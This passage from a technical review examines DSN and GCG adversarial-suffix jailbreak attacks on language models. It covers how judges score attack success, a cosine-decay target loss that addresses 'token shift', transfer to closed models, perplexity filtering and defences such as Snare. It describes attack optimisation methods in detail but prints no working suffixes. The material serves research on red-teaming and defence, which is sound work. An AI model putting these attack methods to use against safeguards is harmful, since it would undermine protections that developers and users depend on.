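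*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It compares four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, with 6,642 human labels on responses from five attack methods, one of which is GCG. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests. These results differ from Mu's at least partly because people labeled only responses that StrongREJECT had already scored as harmful, which leaves out nearly all the plain refusals that judges get right. The results therefore measure how well a judge separates real successes from convincing failures, not how often it is right overall.

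Convincing failures matter for DSN because a loss that suppresses refusals is likely to produce them. The findings on voting also match the overlap in Zhou and colleagues' own data. The judges' averaged scores did not correlate clearly with the human ratings, and on some behaviors the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. One judge was right on 54% of all responses but on only 17% of those that every other judge got wrong. Attacks that try many times benefit most from such errors, because each attempt is another chance for a false positive. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

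Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) strengthened the case against refusal matching in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, which tested eight attacks on three open models. One attack, translating requests into languages with little training data, had a success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching but 2.7% under a Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. This is presumably because a list of English phrases misses refusals in other languages and counts confused replies as successes. In a separate experiment, they left the requests unchanged and sampled 100 responses to each. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, while the Qwen3 judge found at least one for half of them.

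Ensembles remain in use despite these results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a group of language-model judges, which its developers selected using 859 human-labeled responses to ten attacks on twelve systems. Nine reviewers first labeled the same 40 responses, and a single reviewer labeled the rest. The nine reviewers' reliability was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but lower on the narrower questions of whether it legitimized harm (0.54) or enabled it (0.63). Some of the disagreement between judges and people may therefore come from questions that people also answer differently.

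### Fewer refusals or more harmful answers

A better judge still gives only one number, and that number mixes two effects. An attack succeeds if the model does not refuse and the answer is also harmful:

$$P(\text{harmful})=P(\text{no refusal})\times P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{no refusal})$$

Suppose 40% of a model's non-refusing answers are harmful. If an attack raises the share of non-refusals from 30% to 60% and that 40% stays the same, the success rate doubles from 12% to 24%. The success rate can't exceed 40%, even if the model never refuses.

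In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found that GCG already works mostly through the first factor. They saved the suffix from each step of the search, sampled many responses to each and scored them with StrongREJECT. The scores tended to fall into three clusters: refusals, compliant answers that were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. As the search against Llama-3.1-8B went on, refusals became rarer, but the harmful share of the remaining answers hardly changed.

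GCG's target rewards agreement and gives no credit for a useful answer, which could explain the flat curves. But Beyer and colleagues saw very similar curves for the REINFORCE version of GCG, whose objective does reward harm, and they could not explain why. StrongREJECT's errors might hide some improvement, but in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harmfulness also stayed largely flat during optimization among responses that StrongREJECT had accepted.

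Beyer and colleagues also tried an objective that only makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible, with no target opening or refusal list. With 50 samples per request, 84% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful response, compared with 79% for GCG's usual target. With a single sample, the usual target did better, 37% to 29%. Moving the model away from its default refusal was apparently enough to expose harmful answers that it would otherwise rarely give, but not to produce them reliably.

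DSN's refusal loss acts on the same factor, which would explain the rescored results. Llama-2 refuses often, so the loss has many refusals to suppress, and DSN's mean is well above GCG's. On Vicuna, GCG already succeeded more than 90% of the time, so few refusals can have been left.

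## October 2024 to 2026: weighting the first tokens, wider tests and transfer

The April 2024 version of DSN kept GCG's target loss and added the refusal loss. In October 2024, Zhou and colleagues changed the target loss to give the first tokens of "Sure, here is ..." more weight than the later ones. They also ran the attack on newer open models and tested its suffixes on closed models.

### Token shift

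The target loss scores each token of the desired opening as if the model had already written the tokens before it. By the fifth or sixth token, the model already has the start of an agreeable sentence as context, and most of the remaining words repeat the request, so they are easy to predict almost regardless of the suffix. The first token is harder to produce because no agreeable text precedes it and the model would usually begin a refusal there.

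A suffix can therefore reach a low average loss while the first token stays improbable. The reply then starts with something else, and the good predictions for the later tokens do not help. Zhou and colleagues call this token shift. To illustrate it, they ran GCG for 500 steps in a pilot experiment and sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps, about 1,000 in all. Liao and Sun had already seen the pattern in GCG's failures. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) also found that the first target token matters a great deal for reusing a suffix elsewhere. Its method splits GCG's search into a stage that ignores the particular request and a stage that fits the suffix to it.

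In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) suggest why safety training has most of its effect on those first tokens. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that base models without safety training gave to each next token. For both kinds of reply, this probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then leveled off. So a base model already continues a refusal well once one has begun.

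That leaves safety training little to teach at later positions. When training raises the probability $q$ of a token, the gradient on that token's raw score has size $1-q$. A token with a probability of 0.95 therefore gets about a twentieth of the gradient of a very unlikely token. Lyu and colleagues prove that the changes concentrate in the first tokens if the later ones are nearly certain. In their measurements, the later probabilities were only around 0.5, which would halve the gradient, not remove it, so the proof describes an extreme version of what happens in real models.

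### Cosine decay

Zhou and colleagues respond to token shift by giving the $i$-th of $H$ target tokens the weight

$$CD(i)=0.5+0.5\cos\!\left(\frac{i\pi}{2H}\right)$$

With ten tokens, the weights fall from 0.99 for the first to 0.50 for the last. If they multiply each token's loss, the new target loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}CD(i)\,\log p(y^{\star}_i\mid x,\,y^{\star}_{1:i-1})$$

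Here is how this loss ranks two invented suffixes for a ten-token opening:

| Suffix | Probability of first token | Probability of each later token | Summed loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.95 | 5.07 | 4.93 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 5.98 | 4.74 |

GCG's summed loss is lower for A, and the weighted loss is lower for B. If the software always picks the most likely token, B produces the entire opening, because no other token can have a probability above 0.45, while A almost certainly begins with a different word. Under random sampling, B starts correctly 55% of the time and A 1%.

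The summed loss correctly ranks A above B by the chance of producing the exact ten-token opening under random sampling, which is 0.6% for A and 0.25% for B. But an attacker wants an answer and has little use for that exact sentence, so a good start is worth more than a small chance of a perfect match.

The correction is mild because the first token counts only about twice as much as the last. If A gave the first token a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, its weighted loss would again be the lower one, at 4.24 compared with 4.74. Cosine decay makes token shift less common but doesn't rule it out.

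There is also a problem with the formula printed in the October 2024 version, which multiplies the probabilities by the weights before taking the logarithm. The logarithm then splits each product into a sum:

$$-\log\prod_{i=1}^{H}CD(i)\,p_i=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p_i-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log CD(i)$$

The last sum depends only on the length of the opening. For ten tokens, it adds 2.56 to the loss of every suffix, so the ranking and the gradients are the same as in GCG. The printed version is probably a notation error, since the surrounding text implies weights on the token losses, as in the table above.

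### Dropping the later tokens altogether

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, tested a more drastic version of the same idea. They attribute GCG's limited transfer between models to two unnecessary constraints in its target loss: the fixed opening and the penalty on harmless differences in later tokens. For example, Llama-3 and Gemma tend to print "Step 1" in bold, but Llama-2 does not. Optimizing a suffix to match such details ties it to one model.

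They remove the first constraint by stating the desired opening in the prompt, so that the model has an instruction to follow. They remove the second by computing the loss only on the essential tokens at the start. They trained on 20 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, tested on 200, and repeated each experiment three times. The HarmBench classifier judged the responses. The last column gives the average success rate of the strings found on Llama-3-8B when they were tried on seven other models.

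| Objective | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Transfer from Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, opening adapted to the model | 31.5 ± 27.6 | 50.8 ± 14.7 | 18.4 |
| First tokens only | 25.8 ± 19.6 | 20.7 ± 7.6 | 14.1 |
| Opening stated in the prompt | 51.0 ± 25.3 | 81.7 ± 1.2 | 44.8 |
| Both changes | 85.2 ± 0.3 | 77.8 ± 1.5 | 50.3 |

Scoring only the first tokens did not help by itself, and it lowered the success rate on Llama-2 by 30 points. This looks like the danger that Zou and colleagues saw in using "Sure" as a target. When the prompt stated the opening of the response, scoring only the first tokens raised the success rate on Llama-3 by 34 points but did not improve it on Llama-2.

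The later tokens therefore seem to help when nothing else specifies what the reply should be about. Cosine decay keeps at least half of each one's weight, so it is a safer change than removing them. Yang and colleagues did not test cosine decay, and their attack differs from DSN in other ways, such as placing its string before the request, so their results provide little evidence of how much cosine decay helps.

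### Results on newer models

The October 2024 version compares GCG with the revised DSN on five more models. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested on AdvBench and scored the responses with the HarmBench classifier. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Model | GCG | DSN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 53 | 64 | 11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59 | 62 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 61 | 21 |
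| Qwen2-7B | 65 | 77 | 12 |
| Gemma2-9B | 56 | 71 | 15 |

DSN is ahead on all five, by about 12 points on average. This is stronger support than the rescored April runs, in which DSN led on Llama-2 but not on Vicuna. The gains reflect the combined effect of the refusal loss and cosine decay. DSN's lead is 3 points on Llama-3 but 21 on its close successor Llama-3.1, which suggests that much of the variation between rows is noise.

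The GCG column is more surprising than the DSN column because other papers report much lower GCG success rates. Zhou and colleagues report that GCG succeeds on 59% of requests on Llama-3-8B and 56% on Gemma2-9B, while *SOM Directions are Better than One* reports 1.9% and 5.0%. Yang and colleagues got 31.5% on Llama-3-8B, with a spread of 27.6 points over three runs. All three teams used the HarmBench classifier, so the choice of judge cannot explain the differences.

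The set-ups also differ in other ways. The lowest figures come from tests on 159 HarmBench requests, with a separate suffix for each request and each model's default system prompt. HarmBench requests may be harder than those in AdvBench. The choice of opening also matters, and Yang and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, used "Here is" for Llama-3. I don't think the 1.9% shows that Llama-3-8B is robust, because an attack that combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search reaches 91.2% in the same table. On Llama-2-7B, where researchers had the most practice with GCG, the table's 32.7% is close to the roughly 30% in the first DSN paper.

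The success rate of the same attack on the same model thus varies from about 2% to 59%, far more than any gap between GCG and DSN. The two attacks can be meaningfully compared only when one team ran both in the same set-up.

Zhou and colleagues also put their loss into AutoDAN, which searches for readable prompts instead of arbitrary strings. This variant failed on Llama. The failure may be due more to the search than to the loss, because unmodified AutoDAN succeeded on only 0.5% of requests in Lyu and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B.

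The developers' own repository page, *DSN Jailbreak Attack & Evaluation Ensemble*, reports that on November 7, 2024 DSN ranked first among the white-box attacks on JailbreakBench. Such a ranking compares submitted attacks, each tuned by its own team, so first place would show that DSN was competitive at the time but not which part of it was responsible.

### Transfer to closed models

In the abstract of the July 2025 version, Zhou and colleagues claim "strong universality and transferability to unseen datasets and black-box models". The October 2024 results are narrower. Suffixes found on open models succeeded on GPT-3.5 at average rates of 43% to 60%, and the best suffixes reached 87% to 95%, but only when the model had no system prompt. No suffix succeeded on the GPT-4, Claude or Gemini families.

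The gap between the average and the best suffix is normal for this kind of attack. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that some GCG suffixes work on far more unseen requests than others. The best suffix matters most to an attacker who can test many of them on the closed model, while the average better predicts what one run of the search will produce.

Refusal suppression can transfer further when it acts on the model's internal state. The 2024 workshop version of the IRIS paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reports attack success rates of 86% on GPT-3.5 and 36% on GPT-4. In the 2025 version, Huang and colleagues report 76% on GPT-4o, 48% on o1-preview, 66% on o3-mini and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model. The GPT-4o figure is far above the 22% for IRIS's best single suffix, presumably because a request counts as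 broken if any of several suffixes works. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates do not carry over to the closed models of late 2026.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) helps explain the difference. It links successful transfer to properties including how strongly a request activates the refusal direction without a suffix, and how strongly the suffix pushes the model away from that direction. IRIS optimizes that push directly, whereas a DSN suffix might avoid the listed phrases through some quirk of the model it was trained on. This explanation is unproven because the links are correlations, and the GPT-4 results of DSN and IRIS come from different experiments.

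Yang and colleagues' gains were also smallest on the better-defended models. Their full method raised the success rate from 17.8% to 88.2% on Vicuna, but only from 5.8% to 13.5% on GPT-4.

### Formatting and perplexity

A suffix may stop working if the text around it changes slightly, even on the model that produced it. Zhou and colleagues found that small formatting changes sharply weakened nearly 60% of successful suffixes. Chat software wraps each message in a template before the model receives it, and according to the repository page, different versions of a common software library format Llama-2's conversations differently. An attack could therefore look weaker in a replication because the template had changed, which may be one more reason GCG's reported rates vary so much.

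DSN's suffixes are also easy to recognize. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_{1:i-1})\right)$$

On Llama-2, perplexity is about 9,800 for the suffixes and 402 for ordinary text, which correspond to average losses per token of 9.2 and 6.0, respectively. A filter with a threshold between the two would reject a typical suffix. Zhou and colleagues found that an attacker can make this filter less effective.

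### Defenses and newer open models

Retraining can address the weakness in the model itself. Lyu and colleagues inserted fragments of harmful answers into the middle of refusals and let Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B continue. More than 75% of the results were harmful, so a model that has begun to refuse can still produce a harmful answer. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to resume its refusal after such insertions, using the worst of 32 for each example. After this training, GCG's success rate on 200 HarmBench requests fell from 34.5% to 2.5%.

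They did not test DSN, which might do better than GCG here. The defense makes the model resume its refusal partway through a reply, and DSN's refusal loss also applies there. Tests on another defense, Circuit Breaker, which retrains a model's internal representations, provide some evidence for this. Huang and colleagues' refusal suppression succeeded against it on 25% of requests, compared with 2.5% for GCG.

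*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) retrains the model to mislead the attacker's search. It uses 100 rare tokens as traps and makes suffixes that contain them look promising to the attacker. The search then tends either to stall or to end in a suffix that the defender can recognize. Part of the training makes the model answer suffixes with trap tokens with a harmless reply that contains no refusal. An attacker who relies on refusal matching would mistake that reply for a success and stop. The reply could mislead DSN in a similar way, because the refusal loss would be low even though the model had revealed nothing.

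Across five attacks and three models, the average success rate fell from 53% to 8.3%, and to 1% after Du and colleagues excluded the successes they could trace. They compared twelve defenses, including perplexity filtering, and the best one that did not need a separate guard model still let 10% of attacks through. Two guard models did about as well as Snare but were slower and needed much more memory. The protection has a gap for open models, because an attacker who still has the original weights can search for a suffix on those and hope that it transfers.

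Newer open models have received less attention. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and found that success fell as model size increased. The models also differ in developer and safety training, so size may not be the cause. Checking only how each reply began gave much higher success rates than having GPT-4o judge the content.
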